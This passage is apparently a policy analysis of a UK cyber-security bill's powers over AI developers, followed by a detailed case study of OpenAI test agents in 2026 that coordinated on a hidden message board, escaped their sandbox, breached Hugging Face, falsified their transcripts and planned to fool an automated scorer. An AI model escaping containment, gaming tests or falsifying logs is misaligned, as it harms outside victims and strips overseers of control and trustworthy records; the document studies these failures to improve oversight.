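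Another flaw in the amendment was that it gave data-centre operators suspected of an offence better legal protection than those that obeyed a shutdown order. Operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills, and failing to do so would have been an offence. If the secretary of state suspected such an offence, officials could have closed the premises or switched off the systems. The operator could then have asked the High Court to cancel these measures or award compensation. That right did not cover the original shutdown order, so an operator that obeyed the order at once would apparently have had to rely on ordinary judicial review.

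The Commons did not add the proposal to the Bill. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed them but told ITPro that Britain also needed to rely less on foreign technology (*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). His company would gain from such a change, but he has a point. A developer could serve British customers from a data centre in Texas, which a British minister could switch off less easily than one in Slough.

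### Whom the October clause reaches

Smith says the government's own clause would let ministers regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, but Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes it as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

The two descriptions are compatible because Smith addresses where a company is based and Miller addresses what must happen before officials can act. Smith argues that if a British energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier even if it was based in California. The words Miller quotes suggest that officials would still need an incident before they could use the clause. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* summarises the government's stated purpose as learning how AI incidents happen and preventing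 repeats. The most likely reading is therefore that the bill could cover a foreign developer, but that ministers could not use this clause to inspect it merely because it was building a dangerous model.

On that reading, the clause would probably not have covered the best-known incidents of 2026. OpenAI lost control of its agents when they broke into Hugging Face and when they took over a German website, but neither victim was a British essential service. The clause would better fit a case in which a power company's network management agent ignored an instruction to stop and cut off customers. If that agent ran on an American model, officials might have questions for both the power company and the developer.

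It is less clear whether a near miss would count as an incident. In August the Bill defined an incident as an event "capable of having" an adverse effect on a computer system. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to change this to "likely to have", according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). If "capable of having" survives, officials could perhaps ask about an agent that tried to steal a power company's passwords and failed. But the duty to report an incident depends on a stricter test of likelihood, so officials might never learn of the attempt.

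An amendment from Lord Ravensdale, in the same list, would have narrowed the category of critical supplier. It would have stopped regulators from designating a company solely because it supplied one operator, and required them to consider how easily customers could replace the company and whether a contract could manage the risk. A frontier developer whose model ran in many hospitals and power stations could still have been designated, but one with a single British customer would not have been.

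### Inspections, fines and appeals

According to Smith, the clause would let officials inspect developers, test their platforms, and make developers run tests themselves. A company that refused could face sanctions.

Under the 2018 regulations, inspectors can already enter a covered company's business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, take statements, and run tests or tell the company to run them. They do not need a judge's approval. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal against a fine or an order to correct a breach. The Tribunal is independent of the regulators.

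Secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers write under an Act, will determine how much of this applies to a developer. Telecompaper reports that the government will consult the industry on these rules. They would have to specify whether an inspector could test an unreleased model or see its weights, and whether a developer could appeal against a test before it took place. Parliament can normally accept or reject such rules but not amend them, so MPs will have less influence over them than over the clause, even though the rules may matter more.

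British inspectors would have one practical advantage over the European Commission because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where they could meet the engineers who build its models. Smith writes that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models of its own, which is true in the sense that DeepMind is foreign-owned. Inspectors would have much the same difficulty as the Commission in reaching OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff and records in California.

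Another part of the Bill might reach developers through their customers. It lets ministers give directions on national security grounds, and in August Baroness Lloyd tabled amendments that would add directions about particular vendors. Lord Holmes said these would create a parallel system for high-risk vendors, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. If a minister could tell a power company to stop using a particular model, the direction would work even against a developer that ignored British inspectors.

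### The AI Security Institute tests by consent

Officials at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, already test frontier models before release. The institute relies on developers to share their models voluntarily, because it is not a regulator and cannot demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release.

In September President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until testing in the United States was complete, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Narayan said that the government had since worked with the White House to keep the Institute's access.

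Lord Tarassenko cited the Hugging Face breach in proposing three amendments concerning statutory powers for the Institute. Other peers wanted to give it smaller roles. Baroness Harding proposed letting it request progress reports on incidents at some digital companies. Baroness Kidron proposed letting it bring a small digital company under the rules if the company posed a disproportionate danger.

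The case for leaving the Institute as it is depends on developers' cooperation. Baroness Lloyd said that its work with developers gave it good insight into what they were doing. Companies may show unfinished work more readily to researchers who cannot punish them. A legal right of access would help if a developer refused, but much less if the US government forbade the developer to cooperate. An American company forced to break one country's rules would probably break Britain's.

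The regulators who can inspect essential services have little experience of frontier models, and the Institute, which does have that experience, cannot inspect. Lord Birt proposed a single cyber regulator, partly because he thought the Bill covered too little of the economy, but Mondaq reports that the government was rejecting the idea. Regulators could take a smaller step and appoint the Institute's staff as inspectors after a serious incident. The 2018 regulations already let them appoint others to inspect on their behalf. Developers might then become more guarded with the Institute, so it would need separate teams for voluntary testing and inspections.

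### Scrutiny, delay and missing duties

Smith mainly complains that ministers introduced a broad power too late for proper scrutiny. The amendment arrived at the last substantial stage, and Smith expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs did get another chance, and had debated the Bill with its AI clause by the end of November. That debate partly supported Smith's complaint, because when Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. We found no report by early December that the Bill had become law.

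Smith also fears that more regulation will delay British access to foreign models, which companies need to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The British delays occurred before the clause existed, so they are not evidence of its effect. A power that officials use after an incident also gives developers less reason to delay than a requirement for approval before release. Uncertainty about the detailed rules could still cause delays until ministers publish them.

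Miller has the opposite worry, that a company may never have watched its agents and so has no oversight to lose. At his firm, HelmGuard, agents changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and one tried to fetch secrets from live systems but was stopped by the firm's defences. These actions happened 50 to 100 steps into a task, and he doubts that anyone would have noticed them without monitoring. Miller sells such monitoring, so he has an interest in a law that requires it, but his evidence still shows why a duty to report incidents works poorly without a duty to keep and check logs.

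The clause answers only part of Polo's objection, by giving officials a power she had said was missing. But by Miller's account, companies would report near misses only if they chose to, and developers would have no general duty to test their models or reduce the risks. Developers would therefore have the most to do after something had gone wrong.

### Responsibility at board level

A Liberal Democrat amendment, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have made boards accountable for cyber security by requiring directors to approve their company's approach to cyber risk, review it periodically and take training. It would have applied to critical suppliers, including any AI developer that regulators designated as one.

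The amendment stated that the board "may be held accountable" for the company's failures, but did not specify by whom or with what penalty. It made the board responsible as a group, whereas the Senior Managers regime in British banking makes a named executive responsible for each area. After an AI incident, a regulator would still have had to work out which director had ignored a warning. The amendment gave regulators no power to remove that director, and we found no such power in the government's AI clause either.

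## What an inspector could have seen: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

Before a regulator can act against a director who ignored a warning, it has to find out who received the warning and what they understood. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how hard that can be. OpenAI's staff, who had far better access than any inspector would have, saw the first signs of trouble more than six weeks before the breach but did not realise what they meant.

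Most of what the public knows comes from two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one of them. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an outside analysis of what the agents did and why. Two of the researchers were from METR, which tests frontier models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. A panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly added its own assessment in September.

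### What staff saw and when outsiders heard

The breach happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents taking the test should have worked separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

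| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they concluded or did | Outsiders informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules | They did not grasp its wider significance | None mentioned |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network, which responders traced to test agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop | None mentioned |
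| 5–6 July | Signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of a shared internal service | They rebuilt the service and fixed the flaws they had found | The maker of the service's software |
| 7 July | No new alert mentioned | Hacking tests resumed | None mentioned |
| 11–13 July | No alert mentioned while agents were breaching Hugging Face | Tests continued | None mentioned |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of an attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe | The public, by Hugging Face |
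| 19–21 July | A new alert, then Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Staff connected the two incidents and stopped the tests | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July |

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the engineers who saw unauthorised traffic in May understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The events of late June are more troubling. Responders correctly worked out then that test agents were using a message board, but by OpenAI's account, the leaders of its incident response did not know about the board or its significance a week later, when they were dealing with the compromised service.

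OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

In August OpenAI learned that its agents had also gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme, but it did not report this until September. It could have waited because it was checking carefully or because it was reluctant to admit another incident. An outsider could not tell which without seeing what staff wrote to each other in the meantime.

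An inspector in this position faces three obstacles. The company may withhold facts, the facts may be in logs that nobody has read, or the agents may behave in ways that nobody can yet explain. A power that helps with one obstacle can be useless against another.

### Facts the company holds back

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and saw more than most outsiders do, but OpenAI restricted what they could examine and publish. It limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out everything staff had noticed in May. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how well the company had investigated and responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. They say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

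They took no fee, although they used roughly $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. They also say they knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their choices about drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing this. But an investigator with a legal right to enter would have much less reason to worry about being invited back.

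OpenAI is therefore the only source for what its staff knew, and its account names nobody. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had warned that the outside review would cover a set list of questions rather than fully investigate the causes. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American air crashes. If OpenAI did not, the reader suggested, the law should compel companies to accept an investigation when an incident is serious enough.

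The power to compel records would help most with this kind of opacity. An inspector would want the incident tickets from 27 June, the messages between the responders and their managers, and anything written before the tests resumed on 7 July. Staff interviews would help almost as much, because a decision not to raise an alarm may leave no document. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine researchers, but mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. An inspector could ask the on-call staff why they let the test continue and whom they told.

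A live feed of the agents' logs would be much less useful here, because it would not show what a manager was thinking. Testing the model independently would not help at all.

To use compulsory powers, officials also need to know that there is something to ask about. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that neither of the two American bodies best placed to receive AI incident reports has a mandate to require them, and that systems developers use only internally are among the least regulated. Alabama opened an official investigation, according to an automatically generated summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), but only after the breach was public. In a case like the Medicare access, a reporting deadline would help officials more than a subpoena. If the access met the FRONTIER Act's definition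 of an incident, the bill would have required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours, far less than the weeks it took.

### Logs that nobody has read

Even if a company hands over everything it has, an inspector may not learn what happened, because most of the evidence is too long to read. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. A single transcript was often many millions of tokens long. Tokens are the fragments of words that models process.

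The three investigators could read only a small part of this. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages. The results were unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which made some malicious acts look more innocent.

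GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule that out. A regulator that used a developer's own model to investigate it would have the same worry. The regulator could reduce the risk by repeating part of the analysis with a rival's model and checking a random sample by hand.

The logs were not fully trustworthy. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, for example by making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. The falsifications investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but skilful ones would be harder to find. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often because the system had reset. An inspector should therefore get copies of the logs while events are still happening, from a system that the agents cannot alter.

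Live access is the most useful power when logs go unread. OpenAI now has software that reads models' written reasoning and alerts staff when it finds signs of cheating or sabotage. Before the breach, it used such monitoring mainly on models that were helping its programmers, and much less on research tests. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this, and it is easier to design an alarm for an attack that has already happened. But if the claim is roughly right, an inspector in June could usefully have asked OpenAI which of its systems nobody was monitoring.

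It is uncertain how long this method will work. In the breach, the agents wrote openly about how they planned to deceive the automated scorer. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but did not try to disguise their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators do not know why, but they suggest that the agents may have been unconcerned because OpenAI tries not to use this reasoning in training.

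A model that learned otherwise might be less frank. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Wijk and colleagues could not work out the meaning of some passages even in the agents' frank reasoning. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that agents are becoming harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity. The agents' written reasoning in the breach gives only limited support for that warning. The breach gives much stronger reason not to rely on the reasoning alone, since an inspector can compare it with network records that the agents did not write.

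Records obtained by compulsion are a poor substitute for live access, because a demand for "all relevant logs" may produce so much material that it takes months to analyse. Interviews can help an inspector decide where to look. Testing the model afterwards can show what it is able to do, but not what a particular agent did on a given night.

Access also requires resources that regulators rarely have. The safety filters on GPT-5.6 Sol at first hindered the investigators, because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI gave them a version without the filters and eventually let them process data at ten times the initial rate. A regulator's right to see the logs would be of little use without a right to the tools needed to read them, or money to buy its own.

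### Behaviour nobody can explain

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks, an explanation Fortune (2026) also gave in July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them, which it did not do. The two reports appeared on the same day and drew on much of the same evidence, so differences in access to evidence can't fully explain the disagreement.

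It is also difficult to explain why the agents were willing to join the attack. More than 90% of those that had been active on the board for several hours beforehand took part. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the other agents. One agent declined because it considered the plan malicious, and nobody has shown why it differed from the others.

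OpenAI offers a partial explanation of the agents' behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on an impossible task kept looking for another way to pass. During training, OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded models that found shortcuts by probing the systems around them, and such probing had become more common in at least one training run. An inspector could not use this explanation to predict when the behaviour will happen again.

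The power to run independent tests would help most against this kind of opacity. An inspector could remove the impossible tasks, change the instructions or keep the agents apart, and see whether the behaviour stopped. OpenAI ran such an experiment and found that the models were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when given the instructions and software that customers use. Wijk and colleagues could not run their own experiments on the main research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Locking it away was sensible, but a law could require developers to keep such a model in a form that inspectors can test under secure conditions.

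Tests are also limited because models often recognise them. The agents in the breach had identified the test as ExploitGym, had read the academic paper that describes it, and planned around how they expected to be marked. Mehta cites research from 2024 in which frontier models deliberately did badly on tests they recognised. A model that behaves well for an inspector may therefore behave differently elsewhere. The breach also suggests that a model may behave worse in a test than in ordinary use, since the agents broke rules partly to pass the test and might otherwise have had less reason to do so.

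If nobody at a developer can explain a model's behavior, records and interviews won't give an inspector the explanation, but they can show that nobody has one, which is worth knowing before the developer continues. An inspector could also ask the staff to predict in writing how a model will behave in the next test, then compare the predictions with the results. Repeated wrong predictions would be a good reason for a pause, even if the inspector understood the model no better than the staff did.

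### The restart on 7 July

The best moment to intervene was probably just before the hacking tests resumed. By then, an inspector could have learned from OpenAI's incident reports that agents in these tests had used a message board, that on-call staff had let them continue, and that someone or something had since taken control of a shared service. The inspector would not have needed to know much about AI to ask whether the same agents were responsible, or what would stop them from doing it again.

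This is easier to see in hindsight. An inspector who received hundreds of alerts a week might have missed these two, as OpenAI's managers did. But unlike the managers, an inspector would have had no stake in getting the test results on time.

Asking the question would not have been enough if OpenAI could have resumed the tests without answering it. Mehta argues that AI governance has put much more work into discovering risks than into making sure somebody acts on them. OpenAI's responders had diagnosed part of the problem two weeks before the breach began, but the company had no rule that forced anyone to act on it.

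### The bank removal test applied to an AI incident

Suppose Congress gave an AI regulator the same removal power as a bank regulator, which must prove misconduct, effect and culpability. The following case involves an imaginary officer at an imaginary developer and accuses no one. In its public account, OpenAI does not say who decided to resume its tests.

Two days after responders find that something has taken over a shared internal service, the officer in charge of testing lets a set of hacking tests resume. Her staff have fixed the flaws they know about. Four days later, agents in those tests break into another company through a previously unknown flaw.

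To prove misconduct, the regulator would look for a law or order that the officer broke. It might find none, since few laws cover a developer's internal tests. It could instead call the restart an unsafe practice, but it would need an accepted standard of prudence to compare the restart with, and the industry has hardly any for testing agents. Ordinary computer security does have standards, and the UN panel's immediate lesson from the real breach was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If experts said the same of this developer, the regulator would have a reasonable case on misconduct, provided the officer was responsible for security.

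Effect looks easier to prove. In banking, the regulator can rely on damage to the bank or its depositors, or on a gain to the banker. The imaginary developer has lost money because it had to shut down models and pay for an investigation. But the main victim is another company, so an AI law would need to count harm to outsiders.

The officer could also dispute that she caused the harm, as Harry Calcutt did when he blamed the economy for his bank's losses. She would argue that no one could have foreseen an attack through an unknown flaw. The regulator would answer that she needed to foresee only that agents which had escaped once were likely to try again, not the exact route they would take. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but only if she knew that agents had caused the first incident.

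The case would probably fail on culpability. Nothing suggests that she was dishonest, so the regulator would have to show that she knowingly ran an abnormal risk or persisted despite an obvious one. In a company like this, one team knows about the strange traffic, another about the message board and a third about the compromised service. The UN panel found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Different people usually run each of these, and it may be that no one person knows enough to see the danger.

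Her defence on obviousness is even stronger. If specialists with complete access took two months to understand the first signs, the risk can hardly have been obvious to a busy executive. An obviousness test therefore perversely gives officers more protection from removal when their company understands its own models less.

Small changes in the facts would change the answer. Suppose that an engineer had written to the officer on 6 July that agents had caused the takeover and would probably do it again, and that the officer had resumed the tests without replying. The regulator could then prove that she knew of the risk. Or suppose that she learned of a second victim in August and told nobody until September, despite a legal duty to report it within 72 hours. The regulator would need to prove only that she knew about the incident and the deadline, not that she understood the model. If she also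 told officials that there were no other victims, the regulator could prove dishonesty.

A regulator can create evidence of this kind before an accident, as bank examiners do with their private demands. After the June alert, it could have told the developer to explain the message board before running any more tests. OpenAI's new internal rules could have a similar effect. Staff should now pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI can change this rule, but while it applies, anyone who overrides it makes a definite choice that others can examine.

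The British duty to take reasonable steps would be easier to enforce here, as it would have been against David Geisen at Davis-Besse. A regulator could ask whether the officer made sure serious alerts reached her, and whether she asked what caused the first incident before letting the tests resume.

### A named person who can say no

*Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, proposes a way to settle in advance who is responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people lose control of AI mainly because organisations gradually delegate that control until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want each important decision to have a named owner. Before anyone acts on the decision, a record should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse it. Someone should add the outcome afterwards.

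An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would see a summary. The supervisor's team would work inside the laboratory with an employee's access, as embedded evaluators would, but a fund shared by all the laboratories would pay for the team. The team could also stop certain actions. The person holding that power would not report to the chief executive. Disagreements would go first to a senior manager, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage.

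In OpenAI's case, the record would have been most useful on 27 June. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that it must cover earlier decisions as well as releases, including decisions to class an incident as minor. A manager would have had to sign the judgement that the test could continue, and anyone who disagreed could have said so in writing. The leaders who handled the compromised service a week later could then have read the judgement and any objections to it.

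The stop power fits the breach less well. The paper lists three actions that a supervisor might stop: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test them. But OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July inside what it believed was a sandbox, and nobody gave the agents permission to leave. To cover this case, the list would need to include restarting a test after agents have broken out of the sandbox.

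Another part of the proposal comes closer to filling this gap. Each laboratory would publish how long it took to build a new system and how long an independent team took to check it. It would also commit in advance to what it must finish before the next important step, which could include reviewing any serious incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that about two months passed between the first signs at OpenAI and an adequate understanding of them, and they want developers to record such delays. A commitment to review serious incidents first might have delayed the restart, but only if somebody had classed the June alert as serious.

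The most obvious danger is scapegoating. A company could make a mid-level manager responsible for decisions that senior executives had effectively made through deadlines and budgets. The paper requires the named person to be senior, and says that reviewers should judge how the person decided, not how things turned out. Someone who made a reasonable decision that ended badly could use the record of it as a defence. But a frontier developer may handle dozens of alerts in a night, and no senior executive can consider each one. If executives sign in bulk, their signatures will mean little, and if on-call engineers sign instead, the blame will fall on the people with the least power. It would be better to make the executive responsible for the rules about what staff must stop and report, and the engineer responsible only for following them.

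People may also write records to protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, and compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. In a laboratory, engineers might object to everything to avoid later blame, which would make the few serious warnings hard to find. Managers might move awkward conversations to the telephone. The paper proposes keeping challengers' names from the public and forbidding anyone to punish them. This would address the fear of speaking up better than the temptation to object to everything. A supervisor could check for both problems by comparing a sample of records with staff interviews and the original alerts. If every objection dates from after the decision, the record was probably written for show.

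Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if laboratories adopt their idea. But they accept that one decision or one person will not always explain a complex failure, and that a supervisor with the power to stop something may never use it. The Swiss financial regulator had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it did not use the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

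The shortage of experts is the hardest of these problems to solve. Supervisors would depend on the laboratory to explain what they were looking at, and most people able to do the job have worked for a laboratory or may want to. To protect supervisors' independence, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that they declare their interests, take outside technical advice and observe a waiting period before joining the company, but these measures would not increase the number of experts.

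A supervisor could partly make up for this by requiring the developer to explain what happened. After the events of early July, it might require the tests to stay off until the developer has explained in writing how the service came under outside control and what the message board was for. The developer's own specialists would then do most of the technical work, with a strong reason to do it quickly. The supervisor would still have to recognise a bad explanation. At Davis-Besse, the operator's explanation of where the acid was coming from was plausible but wrong.
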